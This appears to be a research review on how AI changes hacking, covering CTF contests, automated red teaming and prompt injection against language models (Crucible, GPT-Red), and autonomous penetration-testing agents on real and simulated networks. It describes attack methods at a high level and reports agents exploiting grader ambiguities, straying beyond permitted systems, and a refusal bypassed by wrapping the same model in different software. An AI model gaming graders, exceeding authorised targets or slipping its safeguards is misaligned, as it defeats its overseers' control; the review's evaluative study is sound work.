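In April 2026, Include Security reported that AI working alone still couldn't solve most of the challenges at contests as hard as DEF CON. That may have changed since, because these models can improve a lot in a few months. If it was still true in August, the best human players were contributing something that agents lacked.

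### Does AI level skill or multiply it?

People disagree about whether AI brings weak players closer to strong ones or multiplies existing skill, so that strong players gain most. Hack The Box has drawn both conclusions from NeuroGrid. In March 2026, it announced that AI "levels the playing field". Its later research brief, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, says that AI "amplified prepared teams". Hack The Box sells security training, so it benefits from the second conclusion, which could still be correct.

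AI can multiply a weak team's score by more than a strong team's and still widen the gap between them. If AI takes a weak team from 2 solved challenges to 8 and a strong team from 15 to 25, the weak team's score quadruples and the strong team's rises by two-thirds, but the strong team's lead grows from 13 challenges to 17. The argument that AI narrows the gap relies on the solve-rate advantage being smaller among the top 5% of teams (1.69 times) than among all teams (3.2 times), which doesn't rule out a growing lead of this kind.

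Something similar may have happened at NeuroGrid. Across all active teams, the AI group's solve rate was about 12 percentage points higher. In the top 5%, AI teams solved 1.69 times as many challenges as human-only teams, so the gap there was larger than 12 points if those human-only teams solved more than 18% of the challenges. They almost certainly did, because the average for all human-only teams with at least one solution was 16%.

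Hack The Box sorted teams into tiers by final ranking, not skill, so an average hacker with an excellent agent could be in the top 5%. To find out who gains most, researchers would have to measure people's skill before giving them AI, as RAND did when it found uncertain signs that novices gain more.

The case that AI multiplies attackers' existing skill relies on the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, Hack The Box's contest for companies' security teams. It had 93 accounts labelled as AI agents across 54 teams. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had such an account (68%), compared with 16 of the next 75 (21%). Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, takes this to mean that the people who used AI help were those who needed it least.

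The association could equally mean that agents got these teams into the top 25, though Hack The Box itself warns that it doesn't prove agents improved performance. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of all flags, but this probably underestimates what AI contributed. A player who typed in a chatbot's answer would count as human, and only 46 of the agent accounts were active.

Changes over time are no clearer. The median solution in this series of contests came 26.1 hours after the start in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. Four-fifths of the improvement had happened by the 2025 contest, well before the jump at picoCTF. But the number of teams that solved everything rose from three to 15 in 2026. Hack The Box says the challenges, the competitors and their preparation all changed over these years, and that it can't isolate a cause.

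The school teams at picoCTF are better evidence of levelling than newcomers to a contest, who may be experienced hackers with new accounts. Pupils have had limited time to learn, and better teaching is unlikely to explain why the share of their teams that solve a hard challenge rose from a fifth to a half in one year.

The best picoCTF teams solved every challenge, so nobody can tell from their scores whether AI multiplied their skill. Only contests like Codegate still separated the best teams in 2026, and expert teams there finished far ahead of an AI working alone.

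*Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, from the security firm OtterSec, sketches a curve that would fit both sets of results. In the sketch, results with AI start high even for unskilled players, stay almost flat through the middle, and rise steeply only for the most skilled. The curve is an illustration with no data behind it, but it makes sense that skill would matter little on challenges an agent can finish alone and a great deal on those where it needs help. UMassCTF, a university contest, says agents now clear easy and medium challenges without human involvement.

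If this is right, AI helps novices match experts on challenges up to a certain difficulty, and expertise still helps above that threshold. The threshold rises as models improve, so expertise that helped in a contest one year may not help the next. This would explain why the picoCTF results changed so abruptly. A novice attacker could likewise take on any target below the threshold, while experts would keep an advantage only against harder ones.

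### From flags back to stages

A flag doesn't show how a team found it, so a higher solve rate could come from help at any stage. Difficulty ratings don't show which stage was hard either. A challenge can be hard at the ideation stage because the weakness is obscure, or at the refinement stage because the attack needs many careful adjustments. The AI teams' smaller ratio on NeuroGrid's hard challenges could reflect trouble at either stage. Hack The Box attributes it to a lack of creativity, but published no record of what the teams tried.

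NeuroGrid's results by category are weak evidence about which stages of a search benefit from AI. A larger advantage in categories where players must test many inputs would point to variant generation or refinement. But the AI teams' advantage was largest in secure coding (5.2 times), which is about writing safe programs, and smallest in forensics (1.7 times), which is about working out what happened after an attack. Both are mainly defensive skills. The 36 challenges were also split among nine categories, or about four each, so one odd puzzle could change the order.

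Hack The Box says that AI and human teams were close to equal among the best performers in coding and reverse engineering, but it gives AI advantages of 2.1 and 2.2 times in those categories. Both are larger than the 1.69-times advantage for top teams overall, so they can't show that AI helped the best teams less than usual there. The figures may instead cover all teams.

Solve times provide a little more information. If a team solves a hard challenge five minutes after seeing it, nobody had time to work through many failed attempts by hand, so either the first idea was right or software did the refining. Solve times are less informative when teams delay submitting their answers, as they did at Codegate, or work on several challenges at once.

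The methods of winning teams are a better clue about ideation. Include Security describes a team that won by running several different models in parallel. A coordinating model checked for agents that seemed stuck and passed them useful discoveries from the others. Different models are likely to suggest different approaches, so the team avoids using every attempt on variants of one hopeless idea. Include Security also notes that when teams tie on points and speed decides the winner, those that can pay for more and better agents have the advantage.

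Wrong answers are the best evidence on validation, and most scoreboards don't show them. At picoCTF in 2026, some accounts submitted incorrect flags faster than a person could. Several players told the organisers that their agents had found made-up flags on websites that claimed to have the answers, and had submitted them without checking. The players seem not to have known where the flags came from until the organisers disqualified them. Kearns and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it covers only a small share of participants.

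Contests are changing their rules on AI, which will make their scores harder to compare with earlier ones. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans all generative AI because the organisers think competitors now do best by tuning their agents instead of learning a subject. UMassCTF has created a separate "Old Fashioned" division. South Korea's government instead required the 40 finalist teams in its AI hacking contest to design and build their own agents for one task (안, *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*, 2026). A high score there may mean that a team is good at building agents, which is a different skill from finding weaknesses and could matter more to attackers who leave the search to software.

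## People and automated systems attacking the same AI models

An attack on an AI model is usually a piece of text, and a program can send text far faster than a person can type it. The company Dreadnode runs a free website, Crucible, where people practise such attacks by typing into a chat window or writing a program to send messages. Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of Crucible's capture-the-flag challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. In many of these challenges, the user tries to get a language model to reveal a secret it is meant to withhold. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones.

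### Successes per challenge and per attempt

Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded. The higher figures treat all of a user's attempts at one challenge as a single case, which counts as a success if the user ever solved the challenge. Of the 6,627 cases, 347 (5.2%) involved some automation. The paper sometimes describes this as 5.2% of users, but it is a share of cases, and the average user tried about four challenges.

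Automated cases averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. (The paper calls these averages per session, but they match the total number of attempts only if they are averages per case.) The automated cases were 5% of the total but produced about three-quarters of the attempts. Automated users made roughly 680 attempts for each challenge they solved, compared with about 17 for manual users.

Automated systems therefore did better because they made more attempts, but their advantage was smaller than 59 times as many attempts might suggest. If the attempts had been independent, that many would have made success almost certain. Many were probably variants of ideas that could never work, as in the earlier calculation with fifty variants.

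### Scripts, skill and persistence

The gap between 69.5% and 47.6% doesn't measure what AI adds, and ordinary scripts might account for all of it. Crucible gave users sample code for sending messages. Someone who used it to send a list of prompts counted as automated even if no language model had written any of them, while someone who pasted in prompts written by ChatGPT could count as manual.

Mulla and colleagues also labelled the sessions in a way that favoured automation. They counted any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, then used a statistical classifier and two AI models to help sort the rest. This meant that a visitor who sent three messages and left counted as a manual failure. Suppose 100 people try a challenge by hand, 30 leave after a few messages, and 48 of the others solve it. The success rate is 48% for the whole group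 but 69% for those who stayed, about the same as the automated rate. Crucible had many casual visitors. The median user made 18 attempts in total, and 41% never solved anything.

As at CSAW and NeuroGrid, people chose their own methods, so skill may explain part of the gap. The choice of challenges seems to matter less, because the automated users hadn't picked an easier set. If they had only matched the manual success rate on each challenge they tried, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly the overall manual rate. They did better than manual users on 25 of the 30 challenges, although many of those comparisons include only a few automated cases.

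Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with approaches and leave the variations to software, but their results offer little direct support for this. Users who relied on automation alone solved 76.9% of their challenges, compared with 63.1% for those who combined it with manual work. This isn't good evidence against combining the two either, because someone who solves a challenge with one method has no reason to try the other. The combined group therefore contains many people whose first method had failed.

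The paper also reports that successful manual work was 5.2 times as fast as automated work, and its summary links this to creative challenges. Across all the challenges, the median time was 1.5 minutes for manual solutions and 11.6 minutes for automated ones, a ratio of 7.7. The paper acknowledges that few people would write a program for something they could solve in 90 seconds, so the automated solutions naturally came from cases that took longer.

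On one challenge that the paper gives as an example of systematic exploration, where automation should have done well, manual solutions were 6.7 times as fast as automated ones. So the solve times also don't show that people are better at coming up with ideas and scripts are better at generating variants.

### One automated search against hundreds of people

A fairer comparison would give people and software the same tasks and state what resources each had. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) came closer to this in *The Attacker Moves Second*, with 29 prompt injection scenarios. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. More than 500 people entered their contest. The software ran a search in which one language model suggested changes to earlier attempts and another scored the results.

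The automated search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. Every scenario was solved by at least one person, but that compares a single run of the search with as many as several hundred people. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing software with the average contestant, because open contests attract many beginners. They also note that people put more effort into some scenarios than others. Comparing the number of queries also has problems, because a person spends much longer on each one.

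The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The researchers suspect that running several searches in parallel would help more than running one longer, which suggests that a single search can get stuck on a few ideas. The search used many disguises and formats, but the researchers saw no completely new strategy at a glance.

The automated attacks also relied on human ideas, because the researchers chose which type to use against each defence based on what they thought would work. An attacker who had only the finished program might choose differently.

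### Automated attackers and new ideas

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (November 2024) described coming up with ideas as a weakness of automated attackers. They could produce many attacks, but often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work.

OpenAI divided the work between two models. GPT-4T, a general-purpose model, suggested kinds of bad behaviour to use as goals. OpenAI then trained a separate model to find attacks that achieved those goals, rewarding it both for succeeding and for trying attacks unlike its earlier ones. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that prompt injection had been difficult to automate because no single grader could cover everything an attacker might want. Its method generates the means of grading as well as the goals.

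This separates choosing a goal from finding an attack, but it doesn't separate coming up with ideas for attacks from generating variants of them, because the attacking model still had to choose what kind of weakness to try. Brainstorming goals may be less useful to a criminal than finding attacks, because someone who wants to steal a customer database already has a goal.

OpenAI later trained another attacker to test its Atlas browser. OpenAI's *hardening atlas against prompt injection* says this attacker could find novel, realistic attacks from start to finish. By July 2026, OpenAI had a successor called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) says an early version discovered a new class of attack that worked at least 95% of the time against GPT-5.1.

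Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) qualify this in the accompanying paper, also called *GPT-Red*, saying that the attack was new when their system found it but that other researchers discovered it independently at about the same time. People may already have been using something similar. The organisers of a public contest in late 2025 gave the same name to a strategy they identified in 13,878 entries, which had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies they listed. The shared name doesn't prove that the attacks were the same, and OpenAI's claim concerns a different route into the model. Still, the discovery is better evidence that software can now find an effective idea by itself than that it can find ideas people would miss.

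GPT-Red learned its attack strategies through training. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5 and had it attack a range of other models, rewarding it when an attack worked and the other models when they resisted. This took about as much computing power as the same kind of training for one of OpenAI's main products. In early experiments with only one opponent, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Adding opponents with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied.

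In effect, OpenAI improved ideation through a vast amount of trial and error. Few attackers have the resources to do the same, but they might not need to, because anyone can reuse an idea once it is known. In the 2025 contest, one person's template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. For anyone who copies such a template, the remaining work is mostly variant generation.

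### GPT-Red and its human opponents

OpenAI's headline result is that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios came from the same 2025 contest, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

The contest was open to anyone, and 464 people with varying experience competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. The 50 most active produced about 88% of the activity. Contestants got feedback by reading the AI agent's replies and asking for a verdict when they thought they had succeeded, and they could revise their attacks as often as they liked. They couldn't see which company's model they were attacking, and in most scenarios they also had to keep the agent from revealing the attack in its final reply. GPT-5.1 was added partway through the contest and received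 the fewest attempts.

GPT-Red could test its attacks on the target before submitting a final version. Its testing tool could return the agent's whole sequence of actions, verdicts from AI judges and the probabilities the target had assigned to its words, which the human contestants didn't have. GPT-Red also attacked every scenario, while they chose where to spend their time. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but it had trained against closely related models.

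It isn't clear what the 13% for people measures. OpenAI's announcement describes it as a share of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues report average success rates, from a comparison in which they replaced saved human attacks with new ones from the AI attackers. An average over saved attacks can be far lower than the share of scenarios that people broke. For example, if ten scenarios each had eight saved attacks and one of the eight worked, the average success rate would be 12.5%, even though people had broken all ten scenarios.

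People appear to have done better than 13% in the contest's own data. Dziemian and colleagues saved up to nine successful attacks per scenario for each model, and had 109 against GPT-5.1. People must therefore have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios (109 ÷ 9 ≈ 12.1), or about 32%. OpenAI ran its own copy of the contest, so its settings or choice of scenarios may explain some of the difference. For example, the original contest ran GPT-5.1 with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

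Replaying saved attacks also prevents people from adapting. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, a fixed attack from an existing test failed in every scenario where people had collectively succeeded. GPT-Red's 84% is still a very strong result for one system, but it doesn't show that GPT-Red is six times as good as a skilled person with the same feedback. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red hasn't explored.

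In one demonstration outside the prepared scenarios, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. But OpenAI had given it the goals, a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on. An outside attacker would usually have to build a simulation or do without one.

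### An ordinary model as the attacker

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so its score is weak evidence of what attackers can do now. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 with only a prompt telling it to attack, a setup much closer to what an outsider has.

When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack for each scenario and couldn't test it, its average success rate was about the same as that of the human attacks. It did significantly better when it could query the target and revise its attack, though not as well as GPT-Red. If the human figure is an average over saved attacks, matching it is a modest achievement. The gain from testing is more informative, because the attacker was the same model both times.

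In ten other tasks, the goal was to get a coding agent to leak data. GPT-5.5 kept pace with GPT-Red at first but stalled on the harder tasks. This resembles the skill threshold on competition scoreboards, except that the extra expertise here came from GPT-Red's special training instead of a person.

Another experiment by Wallace and colleagues comes closest to separating iterative refinement from variant generation. They gave one model a fixed number of queries to the target and had it either make independent attempts or read the result of each attempt before writing the next. Both versions did better with more queries, but the version with feedback did better than the other at the same number of queries, and its lead grew as that number rose.

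This is good evidence that current models can refine attacks on other models as well as produce more of them. It doesn't show how much they would help a person. A skilled attacker may already be good at reading the results, in which case the model would mostly save time. A beginner who can't read them might gain much more by having the model do it, as the success of RAND's agents suggests.

The attacking model in that experiment was also an internal OpenAI model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Someone using an ordinary commercial model could get more refusals, as many people did in RAND's trial.

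### Checking that an attack worked

Crucible confirmed solutions automatically, as hacking contests do. Validation is harder when software has to judge whether an AI model misbehaved, and attackers that learn from a score can exploit scoring mistakes. Wallace and colleagues say that their attacking models commonly found ambiguities in the rules that led the grader to record a success even though the target had done nothing an attacker would want. They used fixed checks and AI judges to reject illegitimate attacks during training.

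People still found errors that the software had missed. Nasr and colleagues checked their automated attacks by hand. Their contest used human judges for appeals because the automatic scoring sometimes failed. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the saved human attacks against the newer GPT-5.6, the only apparent success turned out to be a grading mistake.

Even a real success may not be repeatable. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Reliability matters more to a company deciding what to fix than to a thief who needs only one success, though the thief still has to know whether a stolen password is genuine.

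### What people still did at Microsoft

Contests fix the target and the goal in advance, but Microsoft's AI red team had to choose both. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations, covering over 100 products, that the team had carried out by October 2024.

The team moved from fully manual testing to testing with help from PyRIT, a free toolkit it built. PyRIT can write variations on a prompt, run known attack strategies and score the answers, so it mostly helps with generating variants, and somewhat with refinement and validation. The team says PyRIT helped it find serious weaknesses faster and cover more possible failures.

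People decided which risks mattered, defined new kinds of harm and designed attacks on whole systems. In one operation, the team got an AI application to reveal the names of internal functions, then used a different attack to make it write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private data. They wrote the prompts by hand. The difficult part was ideation across several steps, because the team had to see how separate weaknesses could be combined.

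Sometimes the best way into a system had little to do with AI. The team found that one video-processing application used an outdated component with a well-known type of flaw, which could have let an attacker reach internal resources. A program that only sent prompts to the model would have missed this flaw.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also relied on people to judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity and dangerous weapons, to recognise harms that depend on culture, and to assess how a chatbot treated users in distress. These are good reasons to keep people on a company's red team, but most don't apply to attackers. Someone trying to steal data doesn't need to decide whether an answer would upset a vulnerable user. The human contribution that applies most to attackers is choosing where to look for weaknesses and how to combine them.

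This is an account of one team's experience, with no comparison group, so it can't show how much worse the software would have done alone. It also predates GPT-Red and the agents that now attack whole networks. The team's argument that people are needed for judgement may still hold up better than its examples of what software couldn't plan.

### People and AI attacking together

In principle, a person could supply the ideas and leave the rest to a model. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red was easy to steer with examples or general guidance on strategy, but they don't report whether steering it produced more successes than its own choices did. The combined cases on Crucible don't show whether human guidance helps either, because many of those users had probably switched methods after failing.

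Differences between the results of human and automated red teams may also come from their instructions rather than their abilities, for example if people are asked to explore and software is set up to produce one specific failure. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions given to human and automated red teams in past exercises, including how each automated system was guided towards particular harms.

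None of these studies isolates what AI adds to a person attacking an AI model. They compare people who chose to automate to people who didn't, or compare people to software working alone. None randomly assigns some people an AI assistant and others no assistant. They also don't measure whether AI helps a person most with ideas, variants, refinement or validation, or whether that depends on the person's skill.

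An experiment could measure which stages benefit from AI help by assigning people of known skill to work with a chat window alone, an ordinary script for sending and varying messages, or both the script and an AI agent. Some of those with an agent could use it only to suggest approaches, and others only to revise attacks they had thought of themselves. Everyone would need the same targets, working time and feedback.

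## Agents that carry out the whole search

A person who gives an agent a goal and gets back a finished attack doesn't need help with any particular stage. The stages still matter, because an agent may be much better at some than at others, and a skilled person can help most where the agent is weak. Some of an attacker's work also falls outside the search, such as choosing a victim and not getting caught.

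### RAND's challenges with an agent

In RAND's trial, almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, even with a chatbot and eight hours. In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour. The model fees were less than $20 for the whole set.

The prompts contained no real security knowledge, so this is strong evidence that attacks of this kind no longer require expertise. The uplift for novices is also easy to estimate. If a novice alone has almost no chance of finishing a hard chain and the agent nearly always finishes it, the uplift is roughly the chance that the novice can get the agent running. Researchers wouldn't need a large trial to detect a gain of that size.

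But nobody has run that trial. RAND's researchers operated the agent themselves, and they knew that every challenge had a solution. A beginner might stop the agent too early or fail to install it, though a chatbot can help with the installation.

The retest used newer models and also let them run commands and read the output themselves, so we can't tell from the results how much each change contributed. In the 24-hour contest discussed earlier, the best agents did well with the same 2025 models that the players used, so direct access to the target probably accounts for part of the gain.

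The low cost also needs a small correction, because at least some of the work did not start from scratch. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind on the target, which saved time and money. They warn that an agent attacking a real system could quickly reuse an earlier break-in that the owner had only partly repaired.

### Ten professionals and an agent on a live network

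A real network may have thousands of machines and, unlike a capture-the-flag puzzle, no hints about where to look. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested several agents and ten security professionals on a university computer science network with about 8,000 machines. Each professional had up to ten hours of active work, spread over four days.

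The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, had built an agent called ARTEMIS for the purpose. One model supervises other models and assigns them tasks, and a separate module checks each finding before ARTEMIS reports it. They ran it once with GPT-5 in every role and once with a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Scores depended on how hard each flaw was to find and exploit, and how serious it was.

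| Entrant | Flaws reported | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent (a simpler agent), GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. That is impressive, but its exact rank could easily have been different. The result comes from a single run, and ARTEMIS beat the next person by only five points, while one critical flaw earned eight points for severity alone. ARTEMIS would have come third by number of valid findings.

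Validation was a clear weakness of ARTEMIS. The professionals reported 71 flaws between them, and 69 were real. ARTEMIS got 2 of 11 wrong in one run and 5 of 11 in the other, even though its checking module had already filtered the findings. In one case it reported that a default password had worked when the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

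The paper's summary compares a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. The $18 version used GPT-5 and outscored half of the professionals. The version with mixed models, which came second, cost $59 an hour, nearly as much as a professional. Over ten hours at these rates, each valid finding cost about $30 with GPT-5, $66 with the mixed models and $87 with a professional. The agents' figures exclude the cost of the researcher who watched them throughout and the time needed to weed out false reports.

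ARTEMIS gained most from working on several leads at once. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS assigned another model to investigate while the main search went on. Up to eight of these models worked at the same time, and almost three on average. The second-best professional, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. Following every lead spreads the attempts over more ideas, which helps a great deal, as the earlier calculation with fifty variants showed.

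The agent's search was broad but lacked depth. The best professionals used one flaw as a foothold to get further, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. On one remote-access device, it reported some minor faults but missed a flaw that gave control of a Windows machine. Eight of the ten professionals found that flaw, which required using a graphical interface that ARTEMIS handled badly. However, both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals could break into, because the professionals' browsers refused to load its page.

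Differences like these matter for experts who might use an agent. Suppose an expert and an agent can each find half of the flaws in a network. If they find the same half, the agent adds only speed, but if their findings are independent, they find 75% between them. Lin and colleagues didn't test people and agents together, but the differences in what each missed suggest that a pair would do better than either alone.

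The professionals also differed from one another in which flaws they missed. Together they found 49 distinct flaws, most of which only one or two people noticed. That is far more than either run of ARTEMIS found, but the professionals spent about ten times as many hours. Nobody ran ARTEMIS ten times to see whether its ideas would vary as much.

### Where the 2025 agents got stuck

How an agent organises its search seems to matter more on a real network than on puzzles. On the Cybench puzzles, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% and CyAgent with the same model solved 45.9%, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high as CyAgent. This may be partly because ARTEMIS kept going, while CyAgent stopped after less than two hours. CyAgent also mostly reported flaws that an ordinary scanner could find.

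The same researchers ran another experiment that comes unusually close to separating ideation from the rest of the search. They took four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and reran the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS with five levels of hints. The most detailed hints described the flaw, and the least detailed identified only the machine. Each try could last up to two hours.

ARTEMIS found each of the four flaws at least once. With the most detailed hints, it found three or four of them (the paper's text and table disagree about one). With the two vaguest levels of hints, it succeeded in at most one of eight tries. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting it.

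The size of the network can't fully explain this, because even when ARTEMIS was told which machine to examine, it usually reported a minor flaw there and missed the important one. But ARTEMIS had only one try at each combination of flaw and hint, and chance clearly played a part, since it found one of the flaws with slight hints and missed it with better ones.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

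An agent whose bottleneck is coming up with ideas would gain most from a model that is better at finding flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was supposed to be much better at both finding and exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for each claim separately.

In this review, discovery means finding a weakness in software, and exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working attack. Discovery involves coming up with a lot of ideas. Exploit development seems to depend more on refinement, since the attacker has to adjust an input until it has a precise effect, though deciding how to use a flaw also takes ideas.

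The evidence on exploitation is clear. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Several of these benchmarks give the model a description of the flaw at the start. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, so the model doesn't have to find them.

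No public benchmark for discovery was still hard enough to distinguish the best models. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview reported many more serious flaws after its release, but Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. An older model with the same budget might have found many of those flaws. Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at discovery than older models on the same budget.

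The program curl, which is widely used for transferring data, was a hard test for Mythos Preview because curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools to find and remove the easier flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false ones, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. The result shows that earlier models were good at finding flaws, but one program is not enough evidence to conclude that Mythos Preview was no better.

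Reports from other organisations are more favourable. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Two other companies said it could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. In Microsoft's earlier account of its red team, people did that kind of planning.

Better exploitation can also make validation easier. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview reported fewer false flaws partly because it could build a working exploit, which proves that the flaw is real. Curl's maintainers were pleased with how few false reports there were, even though four for one real flaw is a poor ratio. Having a working exploit could help novices a great deal, because someone who can't judge an explanation of a program's code may still be able to see whether an attack worked.

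### New evidence on discovery

Newer models have made a real gain in discovery more likely. FrontierCyber, a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, has models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges.

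These results don't measure discovery alone, because the challenges set concrete security objectives, and a model may need to exploit a flaw to reach them. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels may not reflect what is difficult for a model.

In November, Geller (2026) reported that AI had a similar advantage in finding flaws in internet-connected devices (*AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*). This is evidence that AI is faster and cheaper, but people might have found the same flaws eventually. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* makes the stronger claim that Astra, with the right tools and access, is able to find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

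### A network with no planted route

The best independent evidence for that claim comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of these networks, which was small and weakly defended. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. Opus 4.6, one of the two models in RAND's retest, averaged 16 steps, so an agent that succeeded on RAND's challenges could not necessarily take over a whole network.

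AISI had planted a route through that network. AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route, so a model has to work out what kind of weakness to look for. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cites AISI figures showing that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs at a median cost of about $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 at $429.

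AISI says that both models treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its earlier networks. If that description is right, the models did both the ideation and the refinement, and the bottleneck that held back ARTEMIS a year earlier was largely gone, at least on this network.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, since a model with that rate would have a perfect record one time in twenty. Every run also had the same target, which is a bigger source of uncertainty. The results are good evidence that the models can beat Zero Energy reliably, but much weaker evidence about how many other networks they could beat.

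A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. Breaking in from outside may be a separate obstacle. In the ransomware model discussed earlier, attackers without AI had a 60% chance of getting in. If an agent did no better at that step but succeeded at every later one, its overall chance of success would be 60%.

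Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for an intruder. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but less to search through. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the public would not get the same help from the released version. The institute nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than this network required.

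The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is the time of the fastest run, not a typical one. AISI compared models with one another, so nobody knows how many professionals could beat Zero Energy or how long they would take.

### Choosing a target and getting a model

Even when an agent carries out the whole search, a person still has to set the goal. OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, among other possibilities, the model can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target "given only a high level desired goal". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects attackers' aims to stay much the same. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly make attackers faster, more efficient and able to attack on a larger scale.

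Ordinary programming offers a rough comparison. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. People typically made most decisions about what to do, while the agent made most decisions about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work from the agent per instruction. Attackers may benefit from expertise in the same way, for example by knowing which company holds valuable data, but the study didn't cover attacks.

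Agents don't always stay on the target they are given. OpenAI says that in a test last summer, AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the permitted systems, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions had named several systems as off limits. This behavior might not matter to an attacker who cares only about getting in, but one who wants to stay unnoticed could lose control of the operation.

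The attacker also needs access to a capable model. OpenAI gives only approved security users access to the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer requests, and it monitors their use. Such restrictions do not always work. In the university experiment, Claude Code refused to take part, but the same underlying model did not refuse when it ran in ARTEMIS. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the surrounding software and prompts.

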